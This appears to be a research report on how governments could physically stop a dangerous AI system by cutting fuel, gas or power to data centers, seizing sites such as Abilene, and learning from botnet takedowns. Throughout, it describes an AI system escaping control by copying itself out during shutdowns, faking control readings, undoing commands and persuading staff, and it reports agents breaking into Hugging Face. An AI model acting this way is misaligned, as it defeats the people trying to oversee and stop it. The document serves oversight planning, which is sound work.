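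A 100-megawatt site with 48 hours of fuel would start with about 336,000 gallons of diesel. A road tanker carries roughly 7,500 gallons, so running longer than that would take about 22 deliveries a day. A 500-megawatt site would need more than 100 a day. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* calls refueling a site of that size during an outage nearly impossible. The company sells competing gas generators and has a strong incentive to make diesel look bad, but these delivery figures support its basic point.

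Blocking fuel deliveries is therefore a second way for a government to stop a site. Police can turn back tankers at the gate without entering the building or understanding its electrical system. But a blockade has no effect until the tanks run low, which could take one to four days at full power. An AI system could copy itself elsewhere in that time.

The site could also keep running much longer, because whoever controls it can save fuel by turning off servers. If the 100-megawatt site cut its power use to 20 megawatts, 48 hours of fuel would last about ten days. At roughly 650 watts per AI "digital employee", the site could still run about 30,000 copies. Officials should therefore not assume that a site will stop on the date its fuel would normally run out.

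The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, tested data centers' endurance more severely than the Virginia events. All the main data centers but one stayed up, while small ones failed over time, according to *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025), a presentation about the experience of the Spanish internet exchange ESpanix. Filling stations had no power, and tanker trucks were stuck in traffic. Workers at one small Madrid data center with a single generator drained fuel from employees' cars, and they had 20 minutes of fuel left when grid power returned.

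During the same blackout, police escorted a tanker to a Spanish water company. A telecommunications company had to ask Portugal's civil protection authorities for help refueling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency*. So when fuel is scarce, the state may already have a large say in who gets it.

But power came back within 18 hours according to Beck Peccoz, and within about 23 according to emergenCITY's *What happens to the Internet when the power goes out*. A typical large data center stores enough fuel to run for longer than that, so the blackout did not test what happens when large sites run out. In an AI emergency confined to one site, the surrounding roads and filling stations would still be working, so only an active blockade would stop fuel deliveries.

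### Data centers with their own gas plants

Behind-the-meter power plants sit on the customer's side of the grid connection and supply the site directly. Developers are building them because a grid connection can take years. Some of these plants run alongside the grid, and others have no connection to it. No utility could stop Vantage's data center in Sterling, Virginia, by opening a breaker, because the site has run entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

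Such plants are still rare, but developers have announced many more. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that, by the research firm BloombergNEF's count, data centers worldwide had 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power operating in March 2026 and about 114 gigawatts planned, across 115 projects. Almost 90 percent of the projects were in the United States.

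Thomas, who runs the data firm Cleanview, found about 90 gigawatts of on-site generating capacity, including some fuel cells, at 59 American data centers by the middle of the year. About 2 gigawatts of it were operating.

| Status in Cleanview's count | Gigawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 2.0 | 2.2% |
| Under construction | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| Permitted | 32.5 | 36% |
| Announced only | 53.3 | 60% |

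BloombergNEF reported 7.5 gigawatts under construction, nearly seven times as much as Cleanview. Much of the difference may come from what each counts as under construction. Cleanview also lists about 7.8 gigawatts at sites where the data center is being built but its power plant may not be.

Cleanview doubts that developers will deliver most of the rest on time. One company, Fermi America, describes its giant Texas project as under construction, but satellite images had shown no noticeable activity there for months because the company had not signed a tenant. Cleanview expects about 3 gigawatts to be operating by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 gigawatts a year later.

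*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) is more optimistic. It counts 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders, even after leaving out speculative announcements. Binding orders are a stronger sign of intent than press releases, but the paper also describes a growing resale market for turbines from failed projects. Its estimate for the end of 2026 is also about 3 gigawatts.

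On-site generation is therefore a small exception today. It matters more for advanced AI than the total suggests, because three-quarters of the operating capacity is at xAI's two Colossus sites around Memphis, which include the largest AI data center in the world.

### Gas, permits and suppliers

A government can still stop a site that makes its own power, but it has to pressure different companies. The times below are rough and apply only if someone has the legal authority to give the order.

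| Lever | Who would act | Time until the chips stop |
|---|---|---|
| Plant controls | The company that runs the power plant | Minutes |
| Gas supply | The pipeline company | Minutes to hours |
| Diesel or trucked gas | Fuel suppliers, or police at the gate | Hours to days |
| Air permit | Environmental regulators and courts | Weeks to months |
| Parts and maintenance | Equipment manufacturers | Months to years |

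Shutting off the gas would usually be much faster than waiting for diesel to run out. Gas is hard to store in large amounts, so most plants depend on what the pipeline delivers. If the pipeline company closed a valve, the turbines would have only the gas left in the pipe beyond it. A single company may supply a very large site. Holbrook and colleagues report that Energy Transfer has contracted to deliver enough gas to a Texas campus to generate about 750 megawatts. Producing that much power from diesel would take seven tankers an hour.

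Careful developers plan for a gas failure. They may have a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas or engines that can also burn another fuel, and suppliers can truck in compressed gas. Many sites add large batteries, mainly because AI work makes power use swing faster than engines can follow. Meta's planned site in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have enough batteries to supply 339 megawatts for two hours. If a site also has a grid connection, officials would have to cut its gas and grid power at about the same time.

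The pipeline company would need a legal reason to close the valve, just as a utility would to open its breakers. Suppliers can reduce deliveries under "interruptible" contracts when pipeline capacity is short, but large AI sites generally want firm contracts. Federal safety regulators can shut down a pipeline, but only if the pipeline itself is hazardous. In Texas, data center developers increasingly build their own gas lines, so the last valve before the plant may belong to a company with a strong interest in keeping it open. Officials would then have to go to the owner of the larger pipeline upstream.

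The company that runs the power plant may be easier to deal with. Developers often hire a specialist to run the plant, such as VoltaGrid for some of Oracle's sites, and the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy does most of the maintenance on its own equipment. Their staff know how to shut the plant down safely and are not employed by the AI developer. The companies would still face a breach-of-contract claim if they acted on an informal request.

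Air permits work best before a plant opens. Oracle and OpenAI's Project Jupiter in New Mexico originally planned gas turbines, split between two power systems that would each emit just under 250 tons of a pollutant a year, the threshold for a much longer federal review. The state's environment department found that the original limits were too close to the threshold to enforce in practice. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells. In August 2026, the state supreme court paused the new permit process. The project's gas pipeline, due that month, did not yet have an approved route.

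Regulators have less effect once the generators are running. They can fine the owner or go to court, but the owner can keep the plant running during an appeal. The Environmental Protection Agency has emergency powers to halt pollution that endangers public health, but those would apply to the exhaust and not to the AI system. Enforcing diesel permits would be no quicker. Virginia mostly limits dirtier backup generators to emergencies and testing, according to News From The States, but the owner of a site that had just lost grid power would say this was an emergency.

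Withholding parts and maintenance would take even longer. A Caterpillar gas engine in constant use needs its first major service after about two and a half years. Breakdowns could come sooner, especially at a site with no grid connection as backup, but a government could not rely on them.

The power plant may also be in a different jurisdiction from the chips. xAI's Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and its gas plant is in Mississippi. That state let turbines there run as temporary equipment without an air permit for up to 12 months, then approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant in March 2026. Tennessee's governor could send police to the data center but could not order the plant to close. Mississippi's authorities could act against the plant, even though the AI system would be running in Tennessee.

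## What would physically seizing or disabling a hyperscale data center involve?

If the companies on site cooperated, officials could probably stop the computers at a hyperscale data center within a few hours of arriving. Carrying the chips away would take weeks and hundreds of people. No government has publicly done either at a large AI campus, so most time and staffing figures are estimates. A campus in Abilene, Texas, has enough public documentation to support these estimates.

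### The Abilene campus

OpenAI trains and runs models in Abilene on chips that Oracle owns, in buildings that Crusoe developed. The campus is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. Epoch AI ranks the campus third among the world's known AI data centers by the power its computers can draw.

Oracle (2025) describes eight buildings on 1,100 acres, or about 4.5 square kilometers, with up to 4 million square feet of floor space. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists Building 3 as a single story of about 485,000 square feet, which is more than eight American football fields.

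All eight buildings were probably running by November 1, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Oracle had confirmed six of them in September, and Epoch AI estimated the date for the other two from the pace of construction. Each building has about 103 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 824 megawatts in total, and the campus cost an estimated $31.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Building 1 has 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If the other buildings each have the same number, the campus has about 400,000.

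The campus draws power from the Texas grid and has a large gas plant of its own, which Oracle plans to eventually use as backup. Liquid coolant circulates through sealed pipes. The initial fill for each building is about two Olympic swimming pools, according to OpenAI. Oracle expects each building to need only about 12,600 gallons a year after that, so turning off the city's water would do little to stop the computers. Inside the buildings, the chips share a unified network, according to Converge Digest, so a single job can use thousands of them. Operators seldom publish the routes of their outside fiber lines, for security reasons.

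Oracle expected nearly 1,700 permanent jobs across the campus and a planned expansion nearby, but Microsoft later took over the expansion, so the campus alone must have fewer. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026) says Oracle sites typically have more than a thousand. These workers include technicians, engineers who maintain the power and cooling, and security teams that work around the clock. If a thousand people each worked 40 hours a week, an average of about 240 would be on site at a time, with more by day and fewer at night. The number of guards is not public, but Data Center Dynamics found that Oracle was advertising for a physical security manager and several night technicians in Abilene.

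### A lawful takeover, in order

Officials with a valid order against an AI system that they believe is running in Abilene would first have to identify the machines it runs on. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the system by its IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. That may lead to a company's network but is unlikely to reveal which rack the system is on. Three companies probably each have part of the remaining information. OpenAI should know which job the model is part of, Oracle which servers are doing that job, and the building's operator which electrical circuits feed those servers.

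A construction filing for Building 2 lists four data halls. If they are equal in size, each has about 12,500 chips and draws 26 megawatts, so officials who found the right hall could leave 97 percent of the campus running. A mistake could also affect Microsoft's machines, which a warrant for Oracle's would not cover. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* describes the 672-megawatt Microsoft site, which was still under construction in July 2026.

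Still, Abilene is an easier case than an ordinary cloud region because OpenAI is the only known user of the campus. If officials could not find the right hall, they could shut down all eight buildings without switching off the servers of thousands of unrelated companies, although OpenAI's own customers might lose service.

Officials would do best to serve the order on all three companies at about the same time, because each will want its lawyers to read it. Calling head office before agents reach the gate could save an hour, but agents might prefer to arrive unannounced if they suspected an employee was helping the system. Federal agents normally have to carry out a search warrant between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. unless a judge permits a night search.

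OpenAI might stop the model before officials reached the data center. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company changed its emergency procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Monitoring software now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the pause worked, officials would only have to check that the system had stopped.

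Entry should be fairly simple if the guards cooperate. The larger job is to account for everyone on site, who may far outnumber the permanent staff. *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026) reports that up to 9,000 workers had been on the Abilene site during construction. Agents also should not walk alone among high-voltage equipment. Six officers in each building, 20 at the gates and control rooms, and 30 engineers and computer specialists would come to about 100 people. A smaller team could shut down a single hall.

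These 100 people would still depend on the site's own staff, who know the equipment and have the right credentials. Agents could give employees a copy of the order to show that the operation was lawful, then have a second engineer watch and record each step. The specialists should have worked in a large data center, because an agent trained to seize laptops would not know which pump had to keep running.

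Next, network staff would disable the external connections but keep the internal ones they needed to control the machines. They would have to do this before an orderly shutdown, because otherwise the system could copy itself elsewhere during the shutdown. The telecommunications companies that serve the site can confirm from their end that traffic has stopped. But isolation would also cut off remote access for engineers at OpenAI's or Oracle's headquarters, who would have to give instructions by phone.

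Staff could then stop accepting new jobs, end the running ones, and shut down the servers and then the storage. Cooling should continue until the chips no longer need it. After that, electricians would open the breakers that feed the halls. Shutting down one building at a time would reduce the load on the grid by about 103 megawatts at each step, a small fraction of the load that Virginia's data centers dropped in July.

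The whole campus could be off three to six hours after officials reach the gate, if an orderly shutdown takes an hour or two per building and crews work on several buildings at once. In the Texas wind farm case, Crusoe asked for at least an hour to shut down one data center, and it had no reason to understate the time. The estimate assumes that officials did the identification beforehand, which could easily take longer than everything else.

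Officials would also have to keep the machines off. American workplace safety rules require employers to put a lock and a tag on the power supply of a machine under repair, so that nobody turns it on by mistake. Officials could use their own locks in the same way and have the companies cancel remote access to the site. Guarding one post day and night takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, so even 25 posts would need about 105 people. Some engineers would also have to stay, because the coolant and electrical equipment need maintenance even when the computers are off.

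### The emergency power-off

Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off, a control that cuts electricity to all the equipment in the room at once. Its main purpose is to protect people, especially firefighters, from live equipment. It also disconnects the servers from the UPS batteries, so the batteries and generators that would keep a site running after a grid cutoff cannot power the servers.

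Not every data hall has a disconnect that cuts power to the whole room. The National Electrical Code, the model for most American wiring rules, requires one in computer rooms that use a special set of less restrictive wiring rules. Many operators follow the ordinary rules instead, partly because people have triggered these disconnects by accident and shut down a whole room. Officials would have to ask the building's engineers which halls have one.

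Most servers survive a sudden loss of power, but if even 1 percent of the chips in Abilene did not come back on, technicians would have 4,000 to deal with. Crusoe's warning about hardware damage in the wind farm case was self-interested, but it concerned a 30-minute shutdown, and an instant cutoff would be harsher.

Cutting the power suddenly can destroy evidence, because a server loses whatever is in its working memory. That may include the programs it was running, an AI agent's latest instructions and the keys to encrypted disks. The weights and stored logs stay on the disks, but investigators may be unable to read them without the keys. An orderly shutdown lets investigators copy some of the memory first, but it also gives a hostile system or a disloyal employee more time to delete records. Investigators face the same dilemma when they find a suspect's laptop switched on.

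After an orderly shutdown, staff could probably restart the site in a day or two. After an emergency power-off, they might need several days to inspect the equipment, replace failed parts and check the stored data for errors, or longer if they found widespread damage. These are rough guesses, and the cause of the shutdown would also matter. If the site was shut down to stop an AI system, the machines should stay off until investigators know what the system did to them.

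An emergency power-off makes sense if the system is doing serious harm and nobody can isolate the network quickly, or if staff have lost control of the software they would use for an orderly shutdown. If isolation works, shutdown is much less urgent, and there is little reason to risk damaging hardware and losing evidence by cutting the power.

### What it would take to remove the chips

An isolated AI system can keep running while researchers watch it, which may be the best way to learn how it got out of control. But it can still damage the data on its own servers or try to persuade the people watching it, so a government that only wants to end the harm should turn the system off.

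Preserving evidence takes longer than either, because there is so much. Each Blackwell chip has at least 180 gigabytes of fast memory, so 400,000 of them hold 72 million gigabytes. Copying all of that through a single very fast connection, at 100 gigabits per second, would take about 67 days. Investigators would not need to copy everything, since much of the memory is likely to contain repeated copies of the same weights. A sample of the servers, together with the access records and logs, might be enough. Collecting this evidence could take days, and specialists might need months to analyze it.

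A government can take possession of the chips by locking the building and putting guards around it, which gives it control of them on the day it arrives. It can also remove the chips, which is an unusually large moving job.

Nvidia sells many of these chips in racks of 72 that weigh about 1.36 metric tons (3,000 pounds) each. To remove one, workers have to drain and disconnect the coolant lines, unplug the power and network cables, pack the rack, and roll it to a loading dock. The estimate in the table assumes that all the chips in Abilene are in such racks, that four people need four hours to remove each one, and that a truck carries 12. Twenty crews working around the clock would remove 120 racks a day, which would take 240 people in three eight-hour shifts, without days off.

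| | One hall | One building | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12,500 | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Racks | 174 | 694 | 5,556 |
| Weight in metric tons | 240 | 940 | 7,600 |
| Truckloads | 15 | 58 | 463 |
| Days to remove | 1.5 | 6 | 46 |

The number of chips is uncertain. The gentic.news figure of 450,000, for example, would raise the total to 6,250 racks. The handling time is even less certain. If each rack took eight hours, clearing the campus would take three months. The table also leaves out storage, network equipment, and the drivers and police escorts for trucks that would each carry tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

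The government would then need somewhere to put the equipment. An ordinary warehouse could store the racks but not run them. On Epoch AI's figures, each rack accounts for nearly 150 kilowatts of the building's computing load, and it also needs liquid cooling. A government that wanted to use the chips itself would do better to leave them where they are. Removal makes sense mainly if the government expects to lose control of the site, for example in a war, or wants to prevent anyone from quickly restarting the same cluster.

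### If the operator does not help

A judge can fine or jail people who defy a court order, but that takes time. In Abilene, one company's refusal would not necessarily block a shutdown. If OpenAI would not stop its model, Oracle could turn off the servers. If Oracle refused too, the company that runs the building could cut power to the halls. If all of them refused, officials would have to bring in outside electricians and engineers, perhaps from the contractors and manufacturers who installed the equipment. They could need a day or more to reach Abilene and study an unfamiliar site.

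Officials might also be unable to reach the right person. A site with round-the-clock security always has a guard, but at 3 a.m. that guard may have neither the authority nor the training to shut down a data hall. A list of on-call engineers that officials test a few times a year would solve most of this problem very cheaply.

A host country's firefighters have already cut the power to a large cloud data center in an emergency. On March 1, 2026, a fire broke out at an Amazon data center in the UAE after what the company at first called "objects" struck the building. CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* reports that the fire department shut off power to the facility and its generators. Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to TechRadar's *AWS UAE data center hit by outage following military strikes*. However, Amazon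 had every reason to cooperate, and a visible fire is a much easier reason to act on than a suspicious AI agent.

A data center is hardest to disable when nobody can trust its controls. Modern data centers use software to manage power and cooling, and an AI system or a hacker with access to it could show operators false readings or undo their commands. Electricians would therefore have to operate the equipment by hand, lock it, and measure whether power was still flowing. Other people could walk through the halls to check for working racks, which are hard to overlook because they give off so much heat and noise. The utility's meter would help less, since it would not record electricity from a gas plant on site.

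Physically seizing or disabling the hardware would be slow in a building with almost 700 racks of AI chips. Axios points out that a powerful AI system runs on many machines, so disconnecting any one of them would not shut it down. In an emergency, cutting power to a whole hall would be safer than relying on software that might be compromised to pick out individual servers.

For now, a government would have to send people into a data center, but chips that need regular permission to run might one day make entry unnecessary. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an "operating license" without which a chip would stop working, wherever it was. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need much better protection against tampering. Barnett and colleagues are more pessimistic, and give such controls their lowest rating for technological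 readiness, reserved for ideas that lack working prototypes or have important aspects still undefined. They give their highest rating to controls at the level of the data center.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

The "objects" in the UAE were Iranian drones. Late on March 2, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its data centers there and that another had come down near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center (The Nation Thailand, *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*).

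Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from putting out the fires. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026) reports that Amazon first expected recovery to take "at least a day" because it had to assess the buildings, the power supply and safety. Even after power returned, Amazon had to restore service in stages. It brought back basic services before the ones that depend on them and limited how many new virtual servers customers could start, according to status updates archived by IsDown.

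By April 30, Amazon had lengthened its estimate for recovery work in the UAE to several months, and its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

The damage in Bahrain came in stages. Amazon confirmed a second disruption on March 24, after more drone attacks, but did not identify the site or describe any damage (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) dates the loss of a second availability zone to April. An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. Cloud companies put several in a region so that one can fail without stopping the rest, but the loss of the second zone took the whole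 Bahrain region offline.

On September 15, six and a half months after the first strike, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

These repair times are a poor guide to recovery from a lawful shutdown, because Amazon was dealing with fire, water and structural damage during a war, while a government that used the building's own switches would leave it intact. They are better evidence about bombing a data center. Most of Amazon's customers in the two countries had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent, many of them by restoring backups. An AI developer with a copy of its weights in another region could do the same, so an attack might destroy the evidence of what a system had done while leaving the developer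 able to run it elsewhere.

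## What do police takedowns of criminal servers show?

Police have shut down thousands of criminals' servers, including about 200 in a former NATO bunker. These operations have given governments their most practical experience of stopping computers whose users want to keep them running. Police can usually reach the machines, but they often need months or years to prepare, and many criminal networks have come back within weeks or months.

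### Botnets and bulletproof hosts

Criminals build a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, by infecting home and office machines with malware, usually without the owners noticing. Each infected computer, or bot, regularly contacts a control server for instructions, such as what spam to send. A few control servers can direct hundreds of thousands of bots, so police usually target the servers.

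Criminals often rent servers from bulletproof hosts, firms that ignore abuse complaints and police requests. Early ones ran their own networks, which made them fairly easy to identify, but later ones resold other companies' machines. *Platforms in Everything*, by Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, analyzes the records of one such firm, MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police closed in May 2018. Independent merchants bought servers from 394 legitimate hosting companies and offered them on MaxiDed's website, where most listings stated which kinds of abuse they allowed. Customers paid in advance, mostly for short periods, and could rent another server if a hosting company shut theirs down.

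The business was less lucrative than its reputation suggested. MaxiDed charged only 40 to 54 percent more than similar ordinary servers cost. Over seven years it took in $3.4 million but made less than $280,000 in profit. The researchers therefore thought that even slightly higher costs might ruin such a firm.

Police and their partners have several tools, and criminals have an answer to each.

| Tool | What it does | How criminals respond |
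|---|---|---|
| Server seizure | Takes the machine and its data | Restore a backup elsewhere |
| Domain seizure | Takes over the web address that bots contact | Program bots to try other addresses |
| Sinkholing | Redirects bots' traffic to a machine that police or researchers control | Give bots another way to communicate |
| Pressure on upstream providers | Cuts a host's connection to the internet | Buy a connection from another company |
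| Arrest | Removes the people who run the network | Live in a country that will not extradite them |
| Sanctions | Freeze assets and forbid business with named people or firms | Use front companies and cryptocurrency |

The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian host Aeza in July 2025. Four months later it had to sanction a British company that it said Aeza was using to move its infrastructure.

### McColo and the fall in spam

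A journalist and two network companies, not the police, brought about the best-measured takedown. McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose customers ran several large botnets. Researchers blamed it for more than 75 percent of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008). Brian Krebs, then at the Washington Post, gathered evidence for several months and took it to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both disconnected McColo on November 11, 2008.

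McColo got back online four days later through a reseller that apparently hadn't heard about the shutdown, according to *Another one bytes the dust*, an account by the anti-spam organization Spamhaus. McColo's bots began sending spam again, but the network behind the reseller canceled the connection within hours.

When bots in Srizbi, the largest of McColo's botnets, lost contact with their controller, they used a formula to generate new web addresses and tried them one after another. Researchers at the security company FireEye worked out the formula and bought the addresses first, but after about two weeks they could no longer afford to. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) reports that the criminals then set up control servers in Estonia, which about 100,000 bots could reach for about 13 hours. The Estonian provider, which Computerwoche identifies as Starline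 Web Services, cut off the servers before the criminals could do much with them.

Estimates of the fall in spam after McColo's shutdown ranged from 5 to 90 percent, largely because people measured at different points. Many email systems reject most spam from botnets before they count it. Spamhaus counted attempts to deliver spam, including blocked ones, and found a fall of about 60 percent. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) studied seven weeks of records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages a day sent to nonexistent addresses. Afterward it rejected about 50,000 a day, a much steeper fall than in spam as a whole.

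Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, measured the effect over a longer period, using email logs and network traffic from the United States and Japan. They could recognize Srizbi's bots because the malware opened internet connections in an unusual way. At a mid-sized company in Tokyo, Srizbi sent 30 to 45 percent of the spam in the months studied before the shutdown, and 2 to 8 percent in early 2009. Total spam there fell 45 percent, from an average of about 22 million messages a month to 12 million, and was still low six months after the shutdown. But at a Japanese research site, spam had almost returned to its old level by April.

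*Spammers Working to Regain Lost Ground* (InternetNews) reports that Google saw spam in business email fall by 70 percent, then rise by mid-January to 56 percent above its level on the day after the shutdown. That would put it at a little under half of its original level. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that it had fully recovered by the second half of March. McColo's disconnection had therefore reduced the world's spam for about four months. Spamhaus assumed that the disconnection also disrupted any police investigations into McColo's customers.

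### The raid on CyberBunker

German police needed much longer to deal with CyberBunker, a bulletproof host run by criminals. It occupied a former NATO bunker in the village of Traben-Trarbach, with iron doors and five floors underground, according to DW's *German court jails operators of darknet cyber hub* (2021). Police investigated it for five years, tapping its internet traffic and getting undercover officers into the site as a gardener and a cleaner.

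In September 2019, police lured the managers out of the bunker, arrested some of them at a local restaurant and sent in more than 600 officers. The officers found no suspects inside and seized roughly 200 servers, Data Center Dynamics reports. Police also raided sites in other countries, including the Netherlands and Poland.

Most of those five years probably went into building a criminal case. German prosecutors can convict a host only if they prove that it knew about and supported its customers' crimes, as DW explained after the raid. A government that only wanted to stop the servers could have entered the building, or cut its power and fiber lines, much sooner.

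A court convicted eight people in 2021 of belonging to a criminal organization. The leader received five years and nine months, according to a later federal court decision published by HRRS, a German criminal law journal. Prosecutors also opened 227 cases against the host's customers but had to drop most because they could not identify the customers, according to *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany* (Dissent, 2021).

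CyberBunker did not reopen, but malware on other people's computers kept trying to reach it. For *Cyberbunker 2.0*, Lalji and Ullrich (2020) received all traffic to its old internet addresses for two weeks. More than 7,000 addresses sent requests that looked like bot traffic, and one computer was still sending requests every 90 seconds.

### Emotet and LockBit

When police took over Emotet, a botnet whose operators spread other criminals' malware for a fee, they also tried to clean up the infected computers. Authorities from eight countries carried out the operation in January 2021, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). It followed more than two years of joint work, according to Schneier on Security's *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet* (2021).

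Police took about 700 control servers for the Emotet malware offline. Two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands, and Dutch police used their own servers to send infected computers an update that would remove Emotet, WeLiveSecurity (2021) reports. The FBI had gained access to Emotet servers abroad and identified about 1.6 million computers infected over nine and a half months, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. The FBI also notified authorities in more than 50 countries that hosting companies there had compromised addresses, according to the US Department of Justice.

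Ukrainian police arrested two people, but other members of the group remained free. In November 2021, ten months after the takedown, computers infected with another gang's malware, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected computers by watching traffic to the new control servers. That is 8 percent of the FBI's total, although Lumen's count covered a shorter period. The takedown kept Emotet much smaller for at least a year, which is a good result against crime, but it did not eliminate it.

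The ransomware gang LockBit had a new website running five days after police took down its servers in February 2024. LockBit rented out its ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, to criminals known as affiliates. Police from ten countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, took down 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. By then, the case had been open for almost two years at Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors.

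But the police had also copied the gang's records, and they told affiliates so. In May, the United States, Britain and Australia named and sanctioned the alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, which made it legally risky for victims to pay LockBit. The agency reported that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain were down 73 percent. Some of those affiliates probably moved to other gangs, so overall crime probably fell by less. LockBit survived and released a new version of its software in September 2025.

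### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have responded to such comebacks by striking again every few months. Their campaign, Operation Endgame, targets the malware that ransomware gangs use to get into victims' computers. German investigators announced several arrest warrants in the first round, according to *BKA* (2024), a news item on a German public information site. In the second round, they identified 37 suspects and obtained 20 international warrants, heise online's *Operation Endgame 2.0* reports. Police had seized more than 21.2 million euros by then, according to eSecurity Planet's *Operation Endgame Dismantles 1,025 Malware Servers*.

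Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* reports that the third round led to an arrest in Greece. In June 2026, investigators made cryptocurrency worth another 41 million euros hard to spend by flagging it, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026). The newest round, announced on November 12, 2026, involved nine countries and uncovered stolen credentials from 6.4 million victims, according to Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

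| Round | Servers seized or disrupted | Domains | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | 1,300 | *BKA* |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | eSecurity Planet |
| November 2025 | More than 1,025 | 20 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | Shadowserver |
| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | Otto |

These figures count what police took, so they are a poor measure of the harm to criminals. Police targeted DanaBot in May 2025, but it was active again about six months later. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* lists it among the networks that resurfaced. StealC, a program that steals passwords, was a main target in June 2026, yet police found another 102 StealC servers in November. Otto does not say whether criminals set these up after June or police missed them the first time.

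In the same week as the third round, Dutch police seized about 250 servers from a bulletproof host that had come up in more than 80 investigations since 2022. The machines were in ordinary data centers in The Hague and Zoetermeer. They ran thousands of virtual servers, which are rented systems that share a physical machine, so a raid in two cities cut off customers all over the world. Raids like this can cut off innocent customers too.

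Police have the most trouble with peer-to-peer botnets, in which the bots pass instructions to one another, because there is no central control server to seize. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had worked against one called Sality since 2017. On August 31, 2026, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania redirected its traffic and cut its operator off from the bots, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). It is too early to know whether Sality will return. Police disrupted another peer-to-peer botnet, Gameover Zeus, in June 2014, and by July 10 criminals were spreading a variant with a different design, Krebs on Security (2014) reported.

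### What carries over to AI

Malware and AI models both run on physical machines, and police have repeatedly found and entered the buildings that house criminal servers. A hyperscale data center is far easier to find than the 14 Gootloader servers that Dutch police took down in November 2026. But police announce their successes, so these cases are weak evidence of how many networks they never found.

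Investigators could also use a method from botnet research to estimate how many computers an AI system had hijacked. Mori and colleagues estimated the size of the Srizbi botnet with a technique that biologists use to count fish. If A bots contact one site, B contact another, and C contact both, the total is roughly A × B ÷ C. The method assumes that contacting one site doesn't make a bot more or less likely to contact the other, and it gave 210,000 to 275,000 active machines a day. If an AI system attacked many organizations, investigators could apply the same formula to two victims' logs. The estimate would be too low if some copies weren't attacking.

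Cooperation between countries works, but a first joint operation usually takes a long time to prepare. After Operation Endgame's first year, its rounds came five to seven months apart, probably because the same agencies already knew one another and had investigations under way. Those later rounds are the better model for an AI emergency, though even five months would be far too long to wait to stop a dangerous AI system. The Estonian case took less than a day, but it involved only a few servers and a provider willing to disconnect them. Governments could prepare for an AI emergency by agreeing on what evidence a host in another country would need to see.

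Criminal networks tend to return when the people who run them are free and have money. Police could arrest people who were running a dangerous AI system and freeze their accounts, but if the system had escaped its developer, there might be nobody to arrest. Officials would have to find every copy of the weights, cancel the system's passwords and digital keys, and block whatever money it was using to rent servers. Human helpers would be easier to deal with, since police could arrest them or threaten to prosecute them. LockBit's affiliates, for example, left in large numbers once they believed police had their names.

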